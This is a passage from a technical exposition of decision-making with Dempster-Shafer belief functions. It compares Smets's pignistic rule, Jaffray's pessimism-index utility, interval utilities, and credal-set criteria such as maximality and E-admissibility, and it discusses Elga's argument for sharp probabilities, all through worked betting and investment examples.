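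A Bayesian might divide the 0.95 equally among the roomers and give the other 0.05 to an outsider. Shafer worked out the effect of equal division for lower bounds on probabilities, and the figures are the same for a single probability function:

| Roomers | Alibis | Belief in the remaining roomers' guilt | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

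The Bayesian has good reason to let the probability fall, because nineteen alibis out of twenty would be surprising if the burglar lived in the house but not if he lived elsewhere. The alibis therefore cast doubt on the trace. But the size of the fall depends on dividing the probability equally, which the detective may have no evidence for.

### When the two agents make the same choices

For a single decision on a fixed frame, the disagreement has no practical effect. Smets's agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility under BetP, and so does a Bayesian whose probability function is BetP. This also holds for any number of decisions made on that frame before new evidence arrives.

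An observer also cannot recover the belief function from the choices, since infinitely many belief functions have the same pignistic probability, as *Isopignistic Canonical Decomposition via Belief Evolution Network* (2024) notes. An investor with mass 0.4 on state 1 and 0.6 on the whole frame would buy f2, as the original investor did, and so would a Bayesian who started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

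The two agents' probabilities can diverge when the frame changes, as it did for the guard, or when the agents learn something. In Smets's example of the second case, one circuit in a machine has failed. A-circuits are green, and B-circuits are white or pink. Suppose Smets's agent puts mass 0.3 on the broken circuit being an A and 0.7 on it being a B. On a frame of colours, the pignistic probabilities are 0.3 for green and 0.35 each for white and pink, and a Bayesian could hold the same numbers. A reliable sensor then reports that the broken circuit is not pink. The Bayesian raises the probability of an A-circuit to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. Smets's agent moves the whole 0.7 to white and keeps the pignistic probability of an A-circuit at 0.3.

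Smets thinks the colour of the broken circuit gives no reason to change one's mind about its type. He would accept the Bayesian answer if someone had picked the circuit at random, with known chances for each colour. The Bayesian can object that an A-circuit was certain to pass the sensor's test and a B-circuit was not, so the report must favour A at least a little. This objection is persuasive for anyone who gives a pink B-circuit a definite probability, but Smets's agent declines to do so before betting.

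### Repeated trials

We can compare the two methods numerically over a series of trials. In *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, Smets (1994) considers an experiment with a fixed but unknown chance p of success. He assumes that an agent who knew p would believe in success to degree p, a principle he takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. He also assumes that any support a success gives to one value of p must extend to all higher values.

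The resulting belief function behaves as if each trial had a hidden threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and succeeded if p was at least as high as the threshold. A success then shows that p is no lower than that trial's threshold, and a failure shows that p is lower. After r successes and s failures, p must lie between a, the highest threshold among the successes, and b, the lowest among the failures. The agent doesn't know the thresholds, so the mass is spread over the possible intervals. If there has been at least one success and one failure, its density is

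m([a, b]) = [(r + s)! / ((r − 1)! × (s − 1)!)] × a^(r−1) × (1 − b)^(s−1)

The next trial must succeed if its threshold is below a and must fail if its threshold is above b. Smets calculates the belief in each result by integration, but counting gives the same answer. The r + s earlier thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into r + s + 1 gaps, and the new threshold is equally likely to fall in any of them. There are r gaps below a, s gaps above b and one in between, so

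Bel(success) = r / (r + s + 1)

Bel(failure) = s / (r + s + 1)

Uncommitted mass = 1 / (r + s + 1)

To bet on the next trial, the agent can give half of the uncommitted mass to each result. The pignistic probability of success calculated from Smets's formula is then

(r + 1/2) / (r + s + 1)

This is exactly the prediction of a Bayesian whose prior over p is Beta(1/2, 1/2), a distribution that gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 than to those in the middle. A uniform prior gives slightly different predictions:

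| Successes | Failures | Belief in success | Uncommitted | Pignistic, or Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Smets's agent and the Bayesian with the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior make the same bets on the next trial, however long the series continues, but they bet differently on two trials at once. Before any data, two thresholds leave three possibilities: p is below both and both trials fail, p is above both and both succeed, or p is in between and only the trial with the lower threshold succeeds. The agent divides probability equally among these possibilities, so two successes have a probability of 1/3. The uniform prior also gives 1/3, but the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior gives 3/8. The prior that matches the agent's bets therefore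 depends on the betting frame.

### Does the conversion avoid a prior?

Smets argues that when a random process with unknown chances determines the result, the betting frame should include the chances as well as the results. An urn shows why this matters. Half of the balls are black, and the rest are white and red in unknown proportions. Smets's belief function for the colour of the next ball has these masses:

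| Focal set | Mass |
|---|---|
| {black} | 1/3 |
| {black, white} | 1/6 |
| {black, red} | 1/6 |
| {white, red} | 1/4 |
| {black, white, red} | 1/12 |

Dividing them equally among the colours gives black a probability of 19/36, or about 0.53, although the agent knows the chance is 0.5. Equal division on the larger frame gives the correct 0.5.

On that frame, Smets shows that the pignistic probability of a result is its average chance over the chance distributions the agent considers possible, with equal weight on each. In another of his urns, between 30 and 40 of 100 balls are black, between 10 and 50 are white, and the rest are red. Averaging gives probabilities of 0.35 for black, 0.30 for white and 0.35 for red. A Bayesian gets the same numbers by starting with a uniform prior over the chances and conditioning on what the agent knows about the urn.

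Smets proves this for an agent who knows only that the chances lie in some set, but the result does not hold for data from trials. After three successes and one failure, the Bayesian with the uniform prior bets at 0.67. Smets's agent, who spreads the mass evenly over each interval that the data leave for p, bets at 0.70.

Smets stresses that he does not assume a uniform prior and that the two methods merely happen to agree. His derivation does not use one, and his agent can hold a belief about the next trial without any prior over p. But to bet, the agent must divide the uncommitted mass, and in these cases the division has the same effect as a prior, so a critic who finds a uniform prior arbitrary has the same reason to find the bet arbitrary.

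## Jaffray's view: judge each set by its worst and best outcomes

Jean-Yves Jaffray, a decision theorist at the University of Paris VI, worked directly with the belief function instead of converting it into probabilities, so he needed neither a prior nor an equal division. He assumed that the agent can rank evidential lotteries, the mass functions over outcomes that acts produce. His paper *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989) shows what follows if this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A longer French paper, *Généralisation du critère de l'utilité espérée aux choix dans l'incertain régulier* (1989), extends the result to some lower bounds on probability that are not belief functions.

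### The theorem

The axioms concern mixtures, which arise when a known chance decides between two lotteries. If a fair coin decides whether the agent receives lottery m₁ or lottery m₂, the mixture gives each set A the mass 0.5 × m₁(A) + 0.5 × m₂(A). Jaffray kept the three conditions of the original theory: a complete and consistent ranking, continuity and independence. An agent meets them exactly when there is a utility function that reproduces the ranking and satisfies

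U(m) = Σ m(A) × U(A), over all focal sets A

Here U(A) is the utility of knowing that the outcome will be in A and nothing more. The formula holds because every mass function is a mixture of simpler ones, each with all its mass on one set, and the axioms make the utility of a mixture the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. With outcomes written as utilities, the investor's stock f1 is worth

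0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × U({37, 25}) + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × U({37, 25, 23})

Independence needs the most defence. Suppose the agent prefers m₁ to m₂, and a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets one of these or a third lottery r. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets r either way, so only heads matters, where m₁ is better. This argument works only if the mixture correctly describes the agent's information before the toss. Jaffray proved that it does for belief functions by showing that the mixture's credal set contains exactly the probability functions obtained by mixing a member of one lottery's credal set with a member of the other's. For some other lower bounds on probability, the mixture's credal set differs from this collection, and he left those cases out.

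The theorem does not fix U(A) for any set with more than one member. The agent can set U(A) to the average of the utilities in A, which gives the pignistic rule applied to outcomes, or to the lowest or highest utility in A, and satisfy the axioms in each case. The axioms therefore support weighting each set's utility by its mass, but not dividing that mass equally among the set's members. With ten outcomes, the agent could also need a separate utility for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets.

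### The dominance axiom

Jaffray reduced this number with a fourth axiom, dominance. If the worst outcome in A is at least as good as the worst in B, and the best in A is at least as good as the best in B, the agent must rank A at least as high as B. Two sets with the same worst and best outcomes must then have the same utility, whatever other outcomes they contain. For ten outcomes, 55 numbers are now enough, one for each outcome and one for each pair.

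The axiom has a surprising consequence, which Denœux and Shenoy illustrate with two sets of prizes, {$0, $1, $1,000} and {$0, $999, $1,000}. Most people would probably rather receive an unknown prize from the second set, but the axiom requires indifference. The defence is that different acts can produce the same set of prizes. Suppose there are four states and the agent has no evidence about them:

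| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Possible prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | $0 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0, $1, $1,000 |
| g2 | $0 | $0 | $999 | $1,000 | $0, $999, $1,000 |
| h1 | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1,000 | $0, $1, $1,000 |
| h2 | $0 | $999 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0, $999, $1,000 |

Act g1 never pays less than g2 and pays more in states 2 and 3, so the agent should not prefer g2. That rules out a strict preference for the second set of prizes. But h2 never pays less than h1, which rules out a strict preference for the first set. If the agent's ranking depends only on the set of possible prizes, the agent must be indifferent between the two sets.

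Jaffray showed that suitable acts exist whenever A and B meet the conditions of the axiom. One way to build them is to divide the states into two groups. In one group, the first act yields each outcome in A at least once, while the second always yields the worst outcome in B. In the other, the second act yields each outcome in B at least once, while the first always yields the best outcome in A. The first act is then at least as good as the second in every state.

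Jaffray considers a weaker, more obvious dominance axiom, which says only that a set is at least as good as x if all its members are, and no better than x if none of its members is better. The pignistic rule satisfies this axiom because an average always lies between the lowest and highest values. The stronger axiom also compares sets whose ranges overlap, and this rules out the average.

### The pessimism index

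The agent still has to decide how much weight to give the worst outcome. Jaffray used a pessimism index, α, adapted from a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for choosing under complete ignorance. Suppose the agent knows only that an outcome will be at least as good as x and no better than y. The index is the number α for which they would exchange this prospect for a gamble that gives x with probability α and y with probability 1 − α. The utility of a set is then

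U(A) = α × u(worst outcome in A) + (1 − α) × u(best outcome in A)

The index is the weight on the worst outcome, so 1 means complete pessimism and 0 means complete optimism. Denœux and Shenoy's equations follow this convention, but their list of special cases reverses it by giving the worst-case rule an index of 0.

In Jaffray's theorem the index is "local", meaning it can differ from one pair of worst and best outcomes to another. The utilities u express the agent's attitude to risk, where the chances are known, and the index expresses their attitude to ambiguity, where the chances are not known. The agent can assess the utilities and the index separately by comparing simple gambles.

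Jaffray's own example combines the two. A lorry driver replaces a broken engine part with one picked at random from the manufacturer's stock. Parts may be good, acceptable or poor, and the driver knows only that no more than half the stock is of any one quality. At full speed, the journey is worth 2 with a good part, but any other part will break, which is worth 0. At low speed, the journey is worth 1 with a good or acceptable part and 0 with a poor one. Full speed gives a lottery with mass 0.5 on {0} and 0.5 on {0, 2}, while low speed gives 0.5 on {1} and 0.5 on {0, 1}. If these numbers are also the driver's utilities and α is the same for both pairs, the values are

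Full speed: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − α) = 1 − α

Low speed: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − α) = 1 − α/2

Low speed is better unless α is 0, in which case the two speeds are equally good. Jaffray shows that no risk-averse driver with a constant index would prefer full speed. One can therefore recommend low speed to such a driver without measuring their pessimism exactly.

### A constant index

Thomas Strat independently arrived at a similar rule, but used one index, α, for every set. According to Denœux, Strat interpreted α as the agent's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably. In *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (1989), Strat proved that the rule gives the same expected values as a probabilistic analysis that makes the same assumption.

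This cannot be an ordinary probability about the state of the world, because which states are unfavourable depends on the bet. Suppose there is no evidence about who the killer is and α is 0.7. Whether the agent bets that the killer is Peter or that it is not Peter, all the mass is on the set containing both winning and losing, so the agent treats either bet as having a 0.3 chance of winning. These chances add up to 0.6, but under any probability function they would add up to 1. The agent acts as if the killer's identity depended on the bet. Someone might reasonably want to be this cautious, but they would need to justify it by something other than a forecast.

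A single index is much easier to assess than one for each pair, though Denœux and Shenoy note that Strat gave no axioms to justify keeping it constant. Ma and colleagues instead calculate the index from the evidential lottery, so that the agent becomes more cautious as the evidence becomes vaguer. Denœux considers this proposal weakly justified.

The investor can use a constant index to compare the stocks. For f2, the calculation is

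0.4 × 49 + 0.2 × [49α + 70(1 − α)] + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × [2α + 70(1 − α)] = 54.8 − 24.6α

The payoff of 49 does not affect the last bracket because it is neither the worst nor the best of 49, 70 and 2. The values for all four stocks are as follows.

| Stock | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | Pignistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| f2 | 30.2 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| f3 | 2.8 | 26.3 | 49.7 | 21.8 |
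| f4 | 22.3 | 35.8 | 49.3 | 33.4 |

The values at index 1 and index 0 are also the lowest and highest expected utilities in the credal set. Since f2 ranks first at both 1 and 0, it ranks first at every index between them, and Jaffray's investor buys the same stock as Smets's. If f2 were not for sale, the choice would depend on the index. An investor with an index above about 0.67 would buy f1, one with an index below about 0.02 would buy f3, and anyone in between would buy f4.

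No single index reproduces the pignistic rule. An index of about 0.45 matches its value for f2, but f3 requires about 0.59, because the pignistic average also depends on the middle payoff. Jaffray's index is local, meaning it can differ between sets, so his axioms allow more valuations than the table shows. For example, an investor who is completely optimistic about sets whose best payoff is 96, and completely pessimistic about all others, satisfies the axioms and values f3 at 49.7 and f2 at only 30.2.

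### Averaging over outcomes or over states

Denœux and Shenoy use their four acts to argue against the pignistic rule. They apply the equal division to the evidential lottery, which means averaging over the distinct prizes. For g1 and g2, with utility equal to money, this gives

g1: (0 + 1 + 1,000) / 3 = 333.7

g2: (0 + 999 + 1,000) / 3 = 666.3

The agent would prefer g2 by a wide margin, although g1 pays at least as much in every state. That is a serious fault. But it disappears if the agent divides the mass among the four states before calculating the payoffs:

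g1: (0 + 1 + 1,000 + 1,000) / 4 = 500.25

g2: (0 + 0 + 999 + 1,000) / 4 = 499.75

The two calculations differ because g1 pays $1,000 in two states. Averaging over states counts those states separately, while averaging over prizes counts the $1,000 only once. A conversion over states always respects dominance because it gives the same probability function for every act, so an act that pays at least as much as another in every state has at least as high an expected utility.

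Smets's theory lets the agent choose the betting frame, so it does not require them to average over prizes. Smets wanted bets to follow a single probability function, which they do if the agent divides the masses among the suspects but may not if the agent averages over prizes. In the first murder case, a bet on Peter has all its mass on {€100, €0}, and so does a bet on John. A bet on Mary has mass 0.8 on {€0} and 0.2 on {€100, €0}. Averaging over prizes values the three bets as if the chances of winning were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. The two methods give the same values for the stocks because each stock pays a different amount in each state.

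The objection therefore also depends on the premise that acts with the same evidential lottery are equally good. Jaffray and Wakker (1994) call this the neutrality axiom in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*. An agent who averages over states rejects it, since the agent values g1 at 500.25 and h1 at 250.5 even though both acts have the same evidential lottery, with all the mass on {$0, $1, $1,000}.

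### What neutrality costs

Jaffray and Wakker defend neutrality as a way to keep arbitrary judgements out of the calculation. They describe a shopkeeper who wants to predict which television a customer will buy. The shopkeeper knows that 60 per cent of customers own a low-priced television, 30 per cent a medium-priced one and 10 per cent a high-priced one. Customers who buy a new television either stay in the same price range or move up one. This gives mass 0.6 to {low, medium}, 0.3 to {medium, high} and 0.1 to {high}. Unlike the percentages, the number of price ranges in a set is not evidence, so on their view an agent who uses that number adds information that nobody has. Anyone who defends averaging over states has to explain why their list of states is the right one to count.

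Neutrality can make the agent indifferent between an act and one that dominates it. Jaffray and Wakker's example fits the three murder suspects if there is no evidence about any of them. A bet on Peter could win or lose, and so could a bet on Peter or John. The two bets have the same evidential lottery, so Jaffray's agent would pay nothing to add John to the bet. Likewise, with 1,000 suspects, a bet that wins on 999 of them is worth no more than a bet that wins on one. This is hard to accept if the agent has good reason to list the suspects separately.

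Jaffray and Wakker call the apparent violation of dominance "the price to pay for the complete objectivity" of the method. They add that the agent never strictly prefers the dominated act, and that Bayesians also allow ties when an act is better only on an event of probability 0. The comparison is limited, because adding an event of probability 0 never changes the value of a Bayesian's bet, whereas adding John to a bet on Peter or Mary makes it certain to win.

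That difference also violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The agent is indifferent between a bet on Peter and a bet on Peter or John. But if both bets also pay when Mary is guilty, an agent with any index above 0 prefers the bet on Peter or John, which then pays for certain. An index of 0 also violates the principle, because the agent would pay €100 for a bet on Peter but nothing to add Peter to a bet on John. Jaffray and Wakker prove that neutrality and the full sure-thing principle are incompatible unless the agent regards all outcomes as equally good.

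An agent could try to avoid the ties by always preferring an act that dominates another, but Jaffray and Wakker point out that this makes indifference inconsistent. With no evidence, a bet on Mary seems as good as a bet on Peter, and also as good as a bet on Peter or John. These ties imply that the bet on Peter or John is only as good as the bet on Peter, but the agent prefers it because it dominates.

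Jaffray and Wakker instead restrict the sure-thing principle to unambiguous events, those that no focal set straddles. The belief in such an event equals its plausibility, so it has a definite probability. In Smets's example of the broken circuit, the mass is 0.3 on green and 0.7 on {white, pink}. The event that the circuit is green is unambiguous, but the event that it is pink is ambiguous because {white, pink} straddles it. Given neutrality and a continuity condition, an agent obeys the restricted principle exactly when their preferences fit Jaffray's formula, Σ m(A) × U(A). This result grounds the formula in preferences among acts, although the agent still needs the probabilities behind the masses. Denœux reports that Zhou and colleagues later derived both the belief function and the utilities from preferences. He regards their theorem as the closest counterpart so far to Savage's, but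 finds its axioms hard to interpret.

Smets's agent can keep the full sure-thing principle and dominance by averaging over states, but then the value of a bet depends on how many states are listed. Jaffray's agent avoids that dependence but has to treat some bets as equally good, which looks unreasonable when the list is a natural one. Denœux and Shenoy also object that the pignistic rule has no parameter for the agent's attitude to ambiguity, and this objection applies whichever way the agent averages. Smets again answers that a rational bettor needs only a probability, though people often do care about ambiguity.

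### Utilities that are intervals

Jaffray defends independence by treating a belief function as its credal set. Denœux and Shenoy regard this interpretation as incompatible with Dempster's rule. The full version of their paper (2020) rebuilds the theory on Dempster's rule and lets the agent leave some lotteries unranked.

The agent first replaces each focal set with a reference lottery, whose only outcomes are the best and worst in the whole problem. Unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, this lottery can be vague. Suppose someone will receive either $100 or $0 and knows nothing else. They prefer this to a gamble whose chance of winning $100 is 0.2 or less, prefer the gamble if the chance is 0.3 or more, and cannot decide in between. Their reference lottery has mass 0.2 on {$100}, 0.7 on {$0} and 0.1 on {$100, $0}.

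Dempster's rule then reduces the whole prospect to a single reference lottery. If each focal set A has mass u(A) on the best outcome and v(A) on the worst, the utility of the evidential lottery is the interval

from Σ m(A) × u(A) to 1 − Σ m(A) × v(A)

The ends are the belief and the plausibility of getting the best outcome. A bet with mass 1/3 on {$0} and 2/3 on {$100, $0} has a utility between 2/3 × 0.2 and 2/3 × 0.3, or about 0.13 to 0.2.

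The rule also covers cases where the chance of receiving each lottery is vague, which Jaffray's mixtures do not. Suppose the evidence gives mass 1/3 to receiving lottery L1 and 2/3 to receiving either L1 or L2. L1 pays $100 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, and L2 is the bet just described. The agent is sure of getting $100 only if the evidence singles out L1 and L1 wins, which has mass 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The agent is sure of getting $0 if the evidence singles out L1 and L1 loses (mass 6/27), or if it leaves both lotteries open and both pay nothing (mass 4/27), for a total of 10/27. The remaining 14/27 goes to {$100, $0}.

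If the agent can name an exact equivalent gamble for every set, the interval shrinks to a point and the result is Jaffray's formula. His formula therefore does not depend on the credal-set reading he used to defend it. Adding the dominance axiom gives the agent two pessimism indices, and the larger one sets the lower end of the interval. With four outcomes, the agent has to assess at most 24 numbers without dominance, 14 with it, and 4 if both indices are constant. Coletti, Petturiti and Vantaggi's *Rationality Principles for Preferences on Belief Functions* gives conditions under which an agent's preferences over any collection of lotteries, even if incomplete, fit a utility function of Jaffray's linear form.

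One lottery is at least as good as another if both ends of its interval are at least as high. If one interval lies strictly inside the other, the agent cannot compare them. For an investor whose indices are 0.5 and 0.8, the intervals are

| Stock | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 30.3 | 32.3 |
| f2 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
| f3 | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| f4 | 27.7 | 35.8 |

The investor still buys f2, whose interval has the highest lower and upper ends. If f2 were unavailable, they could reject f3 but could not rank f1 against f4, because f4's interval contains f1's. Denœux and Shenoy suggest that someone forced to decide then might choose arbitrarily.

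## Choosing without a single probability: sets of probabilities and goals

Denœux and Shenoy's investor could leave f1 and f4 unranked because the utilities were intervals. Much of the work on incomplete preferences starts instead from the credal set, which is the set of probability functions compatible with the agent's belief function. On this view, the evidence does not single out one of these functions, so the agent has no reason to pick one before acting and uses the whole set instead. If one act is better under some of the functions and a second act is better under others, the agent may have no preference between the two acts.

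### The range of expected utility

Each probability function in the credal set gives an act an expected utility. The lowest of these values is the act's lower expected utility, and the highest is its upper expected utility. Finding them takes no search through the set:

Lower EU(f) = Σ m(A) × (lowest utility of f in A), over all focal sets A

Upper EU(f) = Σ m(A) × (highest utility of f in A), over all focal sets A

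These sums are the minimum and maximum over the credal set because each focal set's mass can be divided independently of the others. The expected utility of f is lowest when each mass goes entirely to the member of its focal set where f has the lowest utility, and highest when it goes to the member where f has the highest. For the four stocks, the extremes and the state probabilities that produce them are as follows.

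| Stock | Lowest | Probabilities | Highest | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 29.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 35.6 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |
| f2 | 30.2 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 54.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| f3 | 2.8 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 49.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| f4 | 22.3 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 49.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |

A cautious investor can choose f2, the stock with the highest lower expected utility. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule that apply to agents with any suitable set of probability functions. Their axioms weaken independence so that an agent can prefer to hedge. Suppose there is no evidence about whether Peter is guilty, and utility equals money. A €100 bet on his guilt and a €100 bet on his innocence each have a lower expected utility of 0, but a half-share in each pays €50 whether or not he is guilty. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent may therefore strictly prefer to split the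 stake, while an expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between the two bets gains nothing from splitting it.

The rule ranks every pair of acts, so the choice does not reflect any indecision. It also judges each act by its own worst case. The investor ranks f2 above f1 because f2's lowest expected utility is 30.2 and f1's is 29.0, but these figures come from different probability functions. Under the function that is worst for f2, f1 has an expected utility of 31.4 and is the better stock.

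### Comparing acts under the same probabilities

An investor who wanted to be completely safe could reject a stock only if its highest expected utility were below another stock's lowest. Denœux calls this strong dominance. It rules out no stock here, because every stock's highest expected utility exceeds 30.2, the highest minimum among the stocks. The test is too demanding because it can use a different probability function for each of the two stocks it compares.

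The statistician Peter Walley's criterion, maximality, removes that mismatch. The agent prefers f to g if f has the higher expected utility under every function in the credal set, and may choose any act to which no other act is preferred in this way. To check a pair, calculate the lower expected utility of the difference between them. The differences between f2 and f4 in the three states are 27, −6 and −23, so f2's smallest lead is

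0.4 × 27 + 0.2 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−23) + 0.3 × (−23) = 0.4

The smallest lead of f2 over f4 is 0.4, so f2 beats f4 under every probability function in the set, although their ranges overlap widely. In Walley's theory, a gamble's lower expected utility is the highest price the agent will pay for it, so the investor would pay up to 0.4 to exchange f4 for f2. The smallest lead of f2 is 5.1 over f3 but −1.2 over f1. Maximality therefore eliminates f3 and f4 and leaves f1 and f2.

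The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test called E-admissibility. An act passes if at least one function in the credal set gives it an expected utility no lower than that of any other available act. The test is stricter than maximality, which allows a different function for each comparison between acts.

Suppose the agent with no evidence about Peter can also take €40 for certain. If p is the probability of Peter's guilt, the €40 is better than the bet on his guilt when p is below 0.4 and better than the bet on his innocence when p is above 0.6. Neither bet is better than the €40 for every p, so the €40 is maximal. But one of the bets is worth at least €50 whatever p is, so the €40 is not E-admissible. The cautious agent still chooses the €40, because she values both bets at 0. Levi and the defenders of cautious choice therefore disagree about whether an agent may choose an option that is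 not best under any single probability of Peter's guilt.

The two tests agree for the stocks. Stock f2 is best under the pignistic probabilities, and f1 is best under the probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4, where f2 is at its worst. Denœux finds the case for f1 with linear programming, a method of optimizing under constraints, by searching for a division of the masses under which no other stock does better than f1. The probabilities printed with the solution sum to 0.9, but the division yields 0.6, 0 and 0.4.

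The case for f1 is weak, because its expectation exceeds that of f2 by at most 1.2, while f2's can exceed f1's by as much as 25.2. Neither maximality nor E-admissibility depends on the sizes of these differences. Levi allowed the agent to choose among the remaining acts by their worst payoffs, which would favour f1, since it never pays less than 23 and f2 can pay 2.

Ronald Yager's regret rule does use the sizes. The regret of an act in a state is the amount by which it falls short of the best act there, and the rule weights the largest regret in each focal set by the set's mass. This gives f2 the least regret, at 15.3, followed by f4 at 24.3, f1 at 40.5 and f3 at 42.9. But regret depends on which acts are available. Denœux shows that under complete ignorance, where f2 also has the least regret, adding a stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 changes the choice to f4, even though the investor doesn't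 want the new stock.

Since the pignistic probability always belongs to the credal set, an agent who maximizes pignistic expected utility over states chooses an E-admissible act. An agent who averages over prizes may not. Averaging over prizes favoured g2 over g1 by a wide margin. If every prize of g1 were $1 higher, g2 would pay less in every state and so would not be E-admissible, but averaging over prizes would still favour it.

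E-admissibility therefore allows Smets's choice but does not support it. The investor may buy f2, which has the highest expected utility under the equal division, or f1, which has the highest under an extreme division. Denœux suggests using a smaller set of probability functions, which might rule out more acts. This set contains the pignistic probabilities for all the finer ways of listing the states, and Nic Wilson showed that it does not include every function in the credal set.

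### Refusing a certain gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that permitting an agent to choose either of two acts does harm over a sequence of choices, even though it looks harmless in a single choice. In his example, an agent who knows nothing about a proposition H is offered two bets, one straight after the other. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H between them, and cares only about money.

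| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

If the agent gives H a probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. A is worth taking when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4, so at least one bet is worth taking whatever the value of p. An agent with p = 0.8 refuses A and accepts B, which is reasonable.

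Suppose the credal set contains every value of p from 0 to 1. Refusing A is E-admissible because it is best if p is 0.8, and refusing B is E-admissible because it is best if p is 0.2. The agent may therefore refuse both and gain nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would do this, and that no plausible rule for choosing with a set of probabilities explains why. He concludes that rational agents have precise probabilities.

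An obvious reply is that the agent should choose a plan for both bets. Accepting both is better than refusing both under every probability function, so refusing both fails even the maximality test. But once the agent has refused A, only B remains, and refusing B is E-admissible when considered alone. The original plan can rule out refusing B only if having refused A changes which choices about B are permissible. Elga objects that someone who has refused A and someone who was never offered A face the same prospects from B, so it would be odd if only one of them had to accept it.

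Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how rational choices must fit together over time, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The main question is whether a rational agent may let past choices constrain present ones. People do this when they keep to a plan, and a plan that secures $5 seems worth keeping. But Elga is right that the agent then no longer accepts B because of its prospects alone.

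Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximizing the lowest expected utility against Elga. An agent who follows the rule can avoid the problem by looking ahead. The agent foresees that after accepting A it would also accept B, turning a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5, and that after refusing A it would refuse B and end with nothing. It therefore accepts both bets. This works for Elga's bets, but it does not show that the rule always leads to good sequences of choices. Teddy Seidenfeld compared the rule with E-admissibility in other sequential problems and preferred E-admissibility.

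Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, replies differently, treating imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp boundary between bald people and others. Each way of making the agent's probability precise requires the agent to accept at least one of the two bets. Refusing both is therefore definitely a mistake, though it may be indefinite which bet the agent should have accepted. This preserves Elga's verdict about the bets without his conclusion about probabilities. It suits agents whose belief is roughly a probability function, but not Smets's agent, whose uncommitted mass is not an imperfectly specified probability.

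With all the mass on {H, not H}, the pignistic probability of H is 0.5 and each bet is worth $2.50, so Smets's agent accepts both and does not need the reply. Elga's argument therefore supports converting beliefs into a probability function before choosing. It does not support dividing the mass equally, because an agent who used p = 0.8 for both choices would also accept at least one bet.

The argument matters beyond betting because an agent with little evidence may find almost every act permissible. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper, Grilo (2026) accepts Elga's conclusion. Grilo therefore dismisses an argument that relies on imprecise probabilities to conclude that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other.

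### Does the credal set represent belief?

Maximality and E-admissibility are easiest to defend if the members of the credal set are interpreted as the probability functions that might be correct. Many users of belief functions reject that interpretation. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, calls it "rather controversial", though he adds that missing data can produce this kind of set. For example, if 60 of 100 surveyed customers own a cheap television, 30 do not and 10 gave no answer, the true proportion of owners in the group is unknown but lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

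The bounds in Shafer's theory come from a different source. In the case of the fallen limb, the 0.9 was the chance that Betty was reliable. If it were a lower bound on the probability that a limb fell, the bound would stay at 0.9 after a second, equally reliable witness, Sally, agreed with Betty. Dempster's rule instead raises the belief to 0.99. If Sally contradicted Betty, the bounds would require a probability of at least 0.9 that a limb fell and at least 0.9 that none did, which no probability function can satisfy. Dempster's rule can still combine the two reports.

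The interpretation also affects how much an agent should pay for a bet. After John's alibi in the first murder case, a cautious agent who used Dempster's rule would pay up to €80 for a bet that pays €100 if Peter is guilty. One who conditioned each member of the credal set separately would pay nothing, because the probability of Peter's guilt could then be as low as 0. If 0.8 is the chance that the witness was sober, the alibi gives no reason to doubt that figure, and €80 is the better price. If 0.8 was only a lower bound on the probability that the killer was Peter or John, nearly all of that probability might have been John's, and paying nothing is justified.

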